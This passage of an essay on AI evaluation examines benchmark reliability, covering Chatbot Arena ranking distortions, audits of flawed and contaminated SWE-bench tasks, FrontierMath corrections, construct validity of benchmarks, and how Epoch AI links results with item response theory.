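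The paper's simulations gave larger gains, but it reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The simulated versions presumably differed in ability as well as luck. Picking a better version is ordinary product development, so only the gain from luck is a measurement error. That gain should shrink as votes accumulate, so a falling rating after launch would be evidence of it. The advantage was still unfair, because academic laboratories had no private versions in the period studied. The researchers have an interest in the result because Cohere competes on the Arena, but they disclose this, and the arithmetic does not depend on it.

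A company can also publish a score for a version that customers never get. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

### SWE-bench and its audits

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report or request along with the code, and passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. In 2023 the best model solved about 2% of the tasks.

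Many SWE-bench tasks turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. By February 2026 the highest score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. This slowdown could easily have been taken as a sign that the remaining tasks were simply hard.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a different explanation. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 49 of these, the hidden tests required a detail that the task description didn't mention. For example, one required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the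 description left out.

Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If no legitimate solution could pass them, the highest score possible without cheating was about 84%, and models had nearly reached it. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The same audit found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the request did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. Such tasks are useful for detecting contamination because a model that passes one has probably seen the answer.

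OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could recite details of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task description and its official solution from the task's ID alone. OpenAI did not say how many tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can work out how many points contamination added.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of software engineers counted 249.

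These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. Weak tests make some flawed tasks easier by accepting incomplete repairs, but the auditors put only 4% to 9% of the benchmark in that group. Not counting those tasks as impossible still gives a ceiling of about 75% to 77%. The best models score higher, so they must be passing some tasks with incomplete or misleading instructions, either by guessing what the programmers wanted or by having seen the code. The number of flawed tasks is therefore a poor estimate of the ceiling, and this also applies to the 84% for SWE-bench Verified.

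The scores behind the rise from 2% to 80% are not directly comparable. The 2023 score comes from the original set of 2,294 tasks, which included unfair ones that were later removed. Models at that time wrote a fix in a single attempt from files that a search program had selected, while current harnesses let a model run commands and try again.

Even scores on Verified are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A model that solved 75% of 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23 would score 71.5% on all 500. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so it re-ran key models and dropped the older results from its main chart. The same month, the SWE-bench team ran current models through a single harness. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench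 February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because they were not self-reported by the companies.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. A model sees a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The best score rose from 3% in May 2025 to 95% in September 2026, which leaves little room to separate the top models.

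Larger reasoning budgets probably explain some of that rise. They also made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the successor test. A chart that joins the two ARC-AGI-2 records does not show the effect of reasoning budgets.

Companies may also tune their models to the puzzle format. The foundation publishes practice puzzles in the same format as the hidden ones, so a company can train for the format without seeing the hidden puzzles. Testing models on new grid puzzles would not reveal this. A new format might, but the early single-digit scores on ARC-AGI-3 are not conclusive evidence of tuning, because the harness also held those models back.

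### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. Tier 4 is its hardest part. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best Tier 4 score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

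The set of problems changed during those fourteen months. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI re-ran only the models that had scored over 10% on the tier for one of these problems, so weaker models could not gain from the repair. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems.

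Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports a higher final count, with errors in 42% of problems. Of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, 19 were faulty. Epoch AI corrected 12 of these and removed the other 7, leaving 43 problems. Two of those are public, and official scores use the other 41, so Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of 41.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that all scores rose on the corrected set and the order of the models barely changed. The errors had hidden some ability, but they cannot explain the whole climb. A score of 5% on 50 problems is two or three correct answers. Even if all of those came from the 31 sound problems, the corrected score would have been about 8%.

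OpenAI's role raises a different doubt, because it funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI and Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, kept their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. They argue that the deal undermines the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking.

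That access is a strong reason to distrust a narrow OpenAI lead on FrontierMath, but a weak explanation of the general rise in scores. Anthropic did not have it, and its Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in June 2026.

### What the remedies cost

Keeping benchmark items private slows contamination, and scores stay comparable as long as the items stay the same. However, fewer people can find mistakes in private items. FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, and Epoch AI did not fully correct the errors until about a year and a half after the first version.

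Regularly replacing a benchmark's items costs more than reusing them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes handwritten items as better but slow and expensive to produce, and items written by a language model as cheap but of doubtful quality. Scores from different editions also can't be compared directly. To link two editions, a tester has to run some of the same models on both, which becomes impossible once a company has withdrawn its old models.

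A dynamic benchmark replaces its items continuously. Chatbot Arena does this by having users write new prompts and judge the answers for free. Its ratings depend on which other models are included and what users happen to ask, so comparisons across years are unreliable. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. Ott and colleagues proposed a more controlled "living" benchmark, with people and AI systems writing items together, but doubted that it was practical enough to be widely adopted.

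Unsolved research problems offer stronger protection, since no training data can contain an answer that nobody has found. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 open problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős problems, chose the ones he thought most significant and difficult. A model must submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs.

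Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%, and four other models solved none. By the rule from the previous section, a model that solves none of 68 problems could still have a true success rate of up to about 4%, so this run alone does not show that Astra is better. Repeated runs are more informative about Astra itself, which found a counterexample to problem 74 in all six attempts.

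One full run of the benchmark costs about $20,000 per model. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts with Astra, including runs with larger budgets, and got solutions to five problems, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

Lean removes disputes about marking but adds work that has little to do with discovery. An OpenAI model's solution to an earlier Erdős problem was 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A low score may therefore mean a model could not find a proof, or found one but ran out of money while translating it into Lean.

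The benchmark also becomes less informative as its problems are solved. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Future models may have seen those solutions in training, so Epoch AI plans to compare models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended. For a model trained after October, that could leave 51 problems. Astra's two successes are among the 17 that would be excluded, so its score on the other 51 is 0%. The problems left after each round are also the hardest, and a fair comparison requires recalculating every old score.

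Epoch AI runs another set of unsolved problems, Open Problems, and each problem has a custom program that checks answers. According to Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, the main cost is paying the mathematicians who write the problems and checking programs. Epoch AI sells access to the programs to help pay for more, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far.

Some measures have no maximum score. An Arena rating can always rise, though users may not be able to judge answers to questions beyond their own knowledge. Time horizons have no limit in principle, but METR's current tasks are too short to measure the best models reliably. The cost of solving a problem remains informative after every model can solve it. Astra's solutions to problem 74 cost between $47 and $271, and a later model might solve it for $5. But Epoch AI calculates these costs from companies' list prices, so a price cut would look like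 technical progress.

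## What a benchmark score is evidence of

A benchmark can have correct answers, private items and top scores well below the maximum, and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they can't measure qualities such as intelligence and openness directly, as they can height. They call such a quality a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers claim it measures.

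Suppose a company publishes a test called MathReason, with 300 word problems in the style of school competitions, each with a whole-number answer. A new model answers 90% of them correctly, and the company announces that the model has strong mathematical reasoning. Four kinds of evidence bear on that claim.

### Four checks on one test

Content validity is how well a test's items cover the ability it is meant to measure. Mathematical reasoning includes proving theorems, deciding which quantities matter in a messy problem and noticing that a question has no answer, and MathReason has items on none of these. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives a real example of a narrower gap. AIME, an American school competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles large numbers, which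 language models often handle badly. Items can also require skills outside the ability being tested. If MathReason's problems are long and wordy, some models will fail because they misread them, and a tester would have to check reading separately to find out.

Criterion validity is agreement between test scores and something outside the test that people care about. For MathReason, this could be the share of mistakes that a model finds in engineers' calculations. If high-scoring models find no more mistakes than low-scoring ones, the test is a poor guide to that work, however good its questions are. Gathering this evidence takes a lot of effort, because somebody has to collect the calculations and find the mistakes independently.

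Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same ability. A model that is above average on MathReason should also be above average on other mathematics benchmarks. Discriminant validity is weaker agreement with tests of different abilities. Suppose that, across 50 models, MathReason scores correlate at 0.80 with another mathematics test and at 0.79 with a history quiz. MathReason then has good convergent validity but lacks discriminant validity. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that such scores don't justify speaking of a mathematical ability, as opposed to a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

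A test can pass one of these checks and fail another. Reynolds cites an experiment by Jung and colleagues (2026), who gave language models questionnaires written for people. The scores correlated with one another much as psychological theory predicts. Sexism and racism, for example, had a correlation of 0.47. But ranking the models by questionnaire score did not match ranking them by behaviour on matched tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

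### What benchmark builders report

Bean and colleagues wanted to know how often benchmark builders supply evidence of validity. They searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences and found 2,189 by keyword. A language model cut these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept 445 and answered a list of questions about each one.

About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, though the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 39% took at least some of their items from data that were easy to get. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

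About 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers' standard was low, since they counted authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35% compared the benchmark with others that test similar abilities, the minimum for a convergent check, and about 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

These figures describe what authors wrote, so a benchmark published without a validity argument could still be a good test. The coding was also fairly subjective. When second reviewers coded 46 of the papers, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The review could not include benchmarks that companies publish outside academic conferences.

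### Checking the tests against each other

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models scored almost the same and four with formatting problems, then calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of the remaining 48. This correlation is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one ranking reverses the other.

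Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated well with each other, but benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias often had correlations near or below zero with others of the same label. Two "bias" benchmarks may therefore measure quite different things, so a company that reports a score on one has not covered what the other measures.

Discrimination was the weak point for capabilities. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers also used item response theory to predict which held-out items a model would get right, either from one ability score per model or from a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a correct answer receives a higher prediction than a wrong one, where 0.5 is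 guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate scores raised AUC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for pairs with one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, so by this measure reasoning benchmarks were no more distinct from knowledge benchmarks than from each other.

The method can detect a difference between concepts where one exists. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmless requests. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal. Scoring the two separately improved AUC by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts.

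Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from how they are marked rather than what they measure. In a regression on all three marking formats, a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The largest effect came from using a language model as the judge. If MathReason agrees with another mathematics test that uses the same judge, some of that agreement may be due to the judge.

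BBQ is a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score reported in recent commercial releases, so a rising score there may just mean that the models reason better.

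The result on reasoning and knowledge may have another explanation. In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, reading and arithmetic scores rise together because older pupils do better at both, even though the two skills are different. Similarly, the open models in this study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and large models do better at almost everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't remove the effect of general ability. They also note that safety tests may agree weakly because people mean different things by safety.

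Kearns tries to take size out of the comparison. The standard way to relate scores to hidden abilities is a latent factor model, to which the thesis adds a second equation:

$$x = Lf + e, \qquad f = w \log n + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ lists one model's scores on many tests, $f$ lists its hidden abilities, and $L$ records how much each test depends on each ability. $e$ captures the effects of quirks in individual tests, such as confusing instructions. The second equation lets abilities depend on the number of parameters $n$, where $w$ is the strength of that dependence and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the abilities that $n$ doesn't explain. MathReason would pass the convergent check if it and other mathematics tests depended heavily on the same ability. It would pass the discriminant check if the history quiz depended on that ability much less.

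Kearns fitted this model to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. It fitted better for its complexity than a model that ignores size, and a dominant general factor disappeared. It also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size.

Size probably explains only part of this, though. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which Kearns describes, found a similar general factor, and size explained only about 25% of its variation. The method also requires knowing each model's size, which companies often keep secret. It is not yet clear whether abilities are becoming easier to tell apart. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer (2026) in which one dimension explained 92% of the variation across four benchmarks in 2023–2024, and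 64% after reasoning models arrived. But Desai and colleagues, who used many more benchmarks, found that the overall pattern was the same in models from before and after October 2024.

### From test to ability to use

Even when a test validly measures an ability, inferring that a model can do useful work with that ability is a further step. Reynolds's point that two well-founded inferences may not combine into a single well-founded one applies here, and his paper explains how to check for the problem.

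Confusion often starts when two studies use the same name for different things. MathReason may give good evidence of "mathematical reasoning", and a separate study may show that systems with good "mathematical reasoning" save engineers time. To see whether the two findings connect, Reynolds would have an evaluator write down the system tested, the cases, the working conditions, the outcome and the period for each study. The MathReason study tested a bare model on competition problems, in one attempt, and counted correct numbers. The engineering study tested a model with a spreadsheet program on a firm's own calculations, months later, and counted hours saved. The studies differ on all five. The model's 90% score on MathReason fits general mathematical reasoning and skill at tidy problems with whole-number answers equally well, and another thousand problems of the same type would not settle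 which description is right.

The inference can fail even when all five match. Suppose that two systems each draft the same 1,000 engineering reports, with at most one error per draft. One study finds that the system with the higher MathReason score makes fewer errors. Another finds that reviewers catch 90% of the errors in these drafts. Both findings are correct, so it is tempting to predict that 10% of each system's errors will survive. In the invented figures below, that prediction is badly wrong:

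| System | Errors in drafts | Caught by reviewers | Predicted to survive | Actually survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low MathReason score | 200 | 190 | 20 | 10 |
| High MathReason score | 50 | 35 | 5 | 15 |
| Both | 250 | 225 | 25 | 25 |

The weaker system makes arithmetic slips that reviewers notice. The stronger one makes fewer errors, but they are more plausible, such as a reasonable-looking assumption that doesn't hold. Its final reports are worse. The correct calculation is

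$$P(\text{error survives} \mid \text{score}) = P(\text{error} \mid \text{score}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{error}, \text{score})$$

The review study supplied only an average for the last term, and that average hid the difference between the systems.

One could object that this is just a badly designed review study, and Reynolds accepts that recording the types of error would have exposed the problem. His argument is then mostly the practical one that evaluators have to keep the details a later user will need, and that somebody has to know the work well enough to guess which details those are. He doesn't estimate how often such failures happen.

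A firm can avoid the problem by testing the finished work. Reynolds describes an imaginary law firm that checks an AI tool on two kinds of request, 200 of each. With the same software and the same review, one kind leaves one defective memo and the other leaves 18. A direct test like this needs no benchmark, but its result applies only to that firm's work, and the firm has to repeat at least part of the test when the software changes.

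### Measuring abilities instead of tasks

MathReason's 90% depends on the problems as well as the model. If the company adds harder problems, the score falls, though the model is unchanged. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the EPAI organisers, has long argued for ability-oriented evaluation, which estimates properties of the system that should hold whatever test it takes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, 2025) presents a working method for doing this.

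They wrote 18 scales to rate what an item demands, from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes, because both make items harder without requiring more skill. For instance, a model that gets a simple sum right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

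OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on these scales. Five people rated a sample and agreed on a consensus level, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.75 to 0.94. The ratings show that a civil service examination, which its makers present as a test of logical reasoning, also requires considerable ability on most of the other scales. They also show that several benchmarks of reasoning about time contain only a narrow range of difficulty.

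To estimate one ability, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items that demand no other ability at a higher level. They plot a model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the natural science items right, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Repeating the hardest items 500 times would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding other models to the comparison would not change its ability either.

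Comparing a model's ability levels with an item's demands can suggest why the model failed. If a model has level 2 in logical reasoning and an item demands level 4, the model will probably fail, even if it knows all the relevant facts. If a model fails a MathReason problem because of its wording, that problem would have a high comprehension demand.

The researchers tested the ratings by training a small statistical model for each of 15 language models to predict success on an item from its 19 ratings. The average AUC was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A language model they trained on the question text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore help most on new benchmarks, where prediction is hardest. Even there, an AUC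 of 0.75 means that if you pick one item the language model got right and one it got wrong, the prediction ranks them in the wrong order a quarter of the time. The decline on new benchmarks was also larger for reasoning models.

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (April 2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks. This is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o solved 71% of the items in the 2025 study, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate on those items.

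The scales have no upper limit, but the items only reach a certain difficulty. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the 2025 study, solved 84% of them, and the best models often succeeded even at level 5. Much stronger models have come out since, and measuring them would take many harder items. The study also predicted performance only on other benchmark questions, mostly factual ones, which leaves open whether the predictions extend to long pieces of work with tools and colleagues.

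### When a ranking is enough

A good defence of ordinary benchmarks, made by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and others, is that rankings of systems often carry over to new data even when absolute scores do not. This happened with the new ImageNet test set and the corrected Humanity's Last Exam. It makes sense if the new data are harder or easier for every system in roughly the same way, because a shared shift doesn't change the order.

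The defence is weaker when the shift does not affect all models alike. A company that tunes its model to a test raises its score on that test and not on others, as Singh and colleagues showed with Chatbot Arena. Sampling error alone can also change the ranking of models with similar scores. Rankings are most likely to agree when the models differ greatly in size, but buyers usually choose between a few at the top. The defence also holds much better for new data of a similar kind than for new tasks. In the study by Desai and colleagues, rankings often changed from one bias benchmark to another.

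Many claims about progress require only a ranking. Researchers can rely on an imperfect benchmark to tell whether a new training method beats the old one, or whether this year's best model beats last year's, if the gap is large and nobody has tuned to the test. In everyday work, researchers mostly use benchmarks for such comparisons.

Claims about the speed of progress need more evidence than a ranking of models. Suppose the best score on a test is 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% in four successive years. The gains are 20, 10 and 5 points, so progress seems to be slowing. But the ratio of right to wrong answers rises from 1.5 to 4, 9 and 19, so by that measure progress seems to be accelerating. Both measures rank the four models identically, so the ranking can't show which one describes progress better.

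Claims about reliability need an absolute error rate on the relevant work. A model can rank first on a benchmark and still make too many mistakes for a hospital to use. Predictions about jobs or productivity also need a success rate, and evidence that it holds in the workplace.

The evidence that benchmark rankings are stable comes from comparing AI systems with one another, so it may not support claims that AI has overtaken people. People and language models don't find the same changes to a test difficult. Bean and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small differences in wording, which human exams rarely test for. A model could therefore beat the human baseline on one version of MathReason and fall below it on a reworded version that people find no harder.

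## Putting many results on one scale and counting their cost

Measuring how fast AI is improving requires results that span years, but Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A test that separated GPT-4 from its rivals in 2023 is too easy for the best models of 2026, and a test hard enough for those models would have given GPT-4 a score near zero. To measure the gap between the two generations, researchers first have to work out how much harder the new test is.

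### Ability and difficulty in one formula

Item response theory solves this problem for school exams, where pupils who sat different papers need comparable marks. In its two-parameter form, the probability that model $i$ gets item $j$ right is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. With $a_j = 1$, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above has an 88% chance. With $a_j = 2$, a model one unit above already has an 88% chance. Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of success, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, equals $a_j(\theta_i - b_j)$.

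The theory also helps testers choose items. An item's information about ability is $a^2P(1-P)$, which is highest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. With $a = 1$, a standard error of 0.3 units requires about 45 items matched to the model's ability, or nearly 570 items so easy that the model gets 98% of them right.

Adaptive testing uses this by giving a harder item after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, so that most items are close to the test-taker's level. Song and Flach proposed the method in a talk at EPAI 2020 to make benchmarks more efficient and robust. De Ayala (2022), in *Appendices A–G for The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory*, distinguishes fixed branching, which follows paths laid out in advance, from variable branching, which picks each item during the test.

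Adaptive testing could save a lot of money, since a single long task can cost many dollars to run. But someone first has to run many models on all the items to estimate their difficulty, and those estimates can go out of date. For example, an item that was hard in 2023 because of its arithmetic is easy for a model that can run code.

### Linking an old test to a new one

Suppose Model A took only an old test, Model C took only a new one, and Model B took both. For simplicity, we can treat each test as a single item with discrimination 1, and a model's score as its chance of success.

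| Model | Old test | Log-odds | New test | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | −1 | | |
| B | 88% | 2 | 12% | −2 |
| C | | | 73% | 1 |

If we set the old test's difficulty at 0, A's ability is −1 and B's is 2. B's log-odds on the new test are −2, so the new test is two units above B, at 4. C is one unit above the new test, at 5. A and C never took the same test, but the scale puts them six units apart. It also predicts that A would get under 1% on the new test and C over 99% on the old one.

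The whole link depends on B. If B's training data had included some of the old test's answers and B's real ability was 1, the new test would be at 3 and C at 4. Every other model tested only on the new benchmark would also move down.

Analysts also can't determine the new test's discrimination from B alone. If it were 0.5, B's log-odds of −2 would put B four units below the new test, which would then be at 6, with C at 8. A second shared model would determine the discrimination. If Model D scores 95% on the old test, its ability is 3. A score of 27% on the new test would then imply a discrimination of 1, while 18% would imply 0.5. Because a difference of nine percentage points on one result changes the estimate this much, analysts need many shared models to get a stable answer.

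### How Epoch AI fits its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this formula with whole benchmarks as the items. A model's score on the benchmark replaces the chance of success, and $a_j$ reflects how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's questions varies. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while a thousand of very different difficulty cover a wide range with more noise.

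In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers fitted the statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They started with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every discrimination at 1. A program adjusted these numbers to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large parameter values.

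The fit alone does not determine the scale. The predictions stay the same if every ability and difficulty goes up by 10, or if they all double and every discrimination halves. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at 0 and its discrimination at 1.

Epoch AI scales its published index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original paper scored these models at 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 index points. The index covers only models with results on at least four benchmarks, and a June 2026 version drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

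On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in results on average. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic has concentrated on code. A single number per model cannot show such differences, and a model that is excellent in one field may get a low index value.

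Besides its own tests, Epoch AI uses independent leaderboards to limit the effect of developers' selective reporting. Anthropic has its own version of the index, with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* explains that too few results link the two versions for Anthropic's scores to be comparable with the public ones.

### Past scores that move

GPT-4 set the index's record in March 2023 and held it for about a year, the longest lead so far according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, the record was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June. GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4, and the top score rose by roughly half that amount in the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.

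These values are estimates that change whenever Epoch AI adds results. New scores on a benchmark change its estimated difficulty, which changes the estimated ability of every model that took it. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are the most likely to shift. Few models do well on these benchmarks at first, so the researchers think the fit tends to overestimate their difficulty.

| Model | Release | Fit to December 2025 | Fit of September 2026 |
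|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 119.1 | 122.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 142.7 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.8 | 147.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 | 153.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in the first fit and trailed it slightly in the second, although neither model had changed. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September they were 162.5 and 161.7. Shifts of this size equal a month or two of progress at the recent pace, so they barely affect a three-year trend but can change which model leads.

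More data is only part of the reason. The earlier fit included some models from before 2023, and Epoch AI has changed how it treats a model's settings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigned 150 to GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, but the later table assigned it to GPT-5 at high effort. Aigazine reports that in March 2026 Epoch AI began using each model's strongest result across all settings. Combining an old copy of the index with a new one would therefore mix scores calculated under different rules.

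### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The analysts kept only the 17 that set a record on release. They fitted one straight line to these, then two lines joined at a break, and tried 5,000 dates for the break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

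Two lines always fit better than one, so the analysts compared the fits using two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, that penalise extra parameters. They resampled the data at random 2,000 times, and the two-line version scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC, the stricter criterion, in about 80%. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date was March 2023 to August 2024. A speed-up is likely, but its size and timing are uncertain. The analysts did not test a smooth curve against the sharp break, and they warn that the estimates for the oldest models are rough.

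A second analysis by Epoch AI, using the September 2026 data, groups models by type instead of date. Records set by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, rose by 14 points a year. Those set by other models rose by 6 points a year up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the break in the first analysis, so at first sight they came too late to explain it.

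The mismatch probably arises because the first analysis requires the two lines to meet, while the reasoning models began about 4.7 points above the older trend. If the reasoning line is extended backwards, it crosses the older one around February 2024. A jump in September could therefore appear as a bend several months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, found an acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a coding test in which models get five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on working under such limits, which may explain the steady trend. If so, the acceleration in the other measures partly reflects what companies chose to train for. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real acceleration.

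### Equal steps

"Twice as fast" makes sense only if a point means the same amount everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI maintains that it does in theory, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The good fit of the logistic formula does not establish this. Let $T = e^{\theta}$ and $B = e^{b}$, and the same formula becomes

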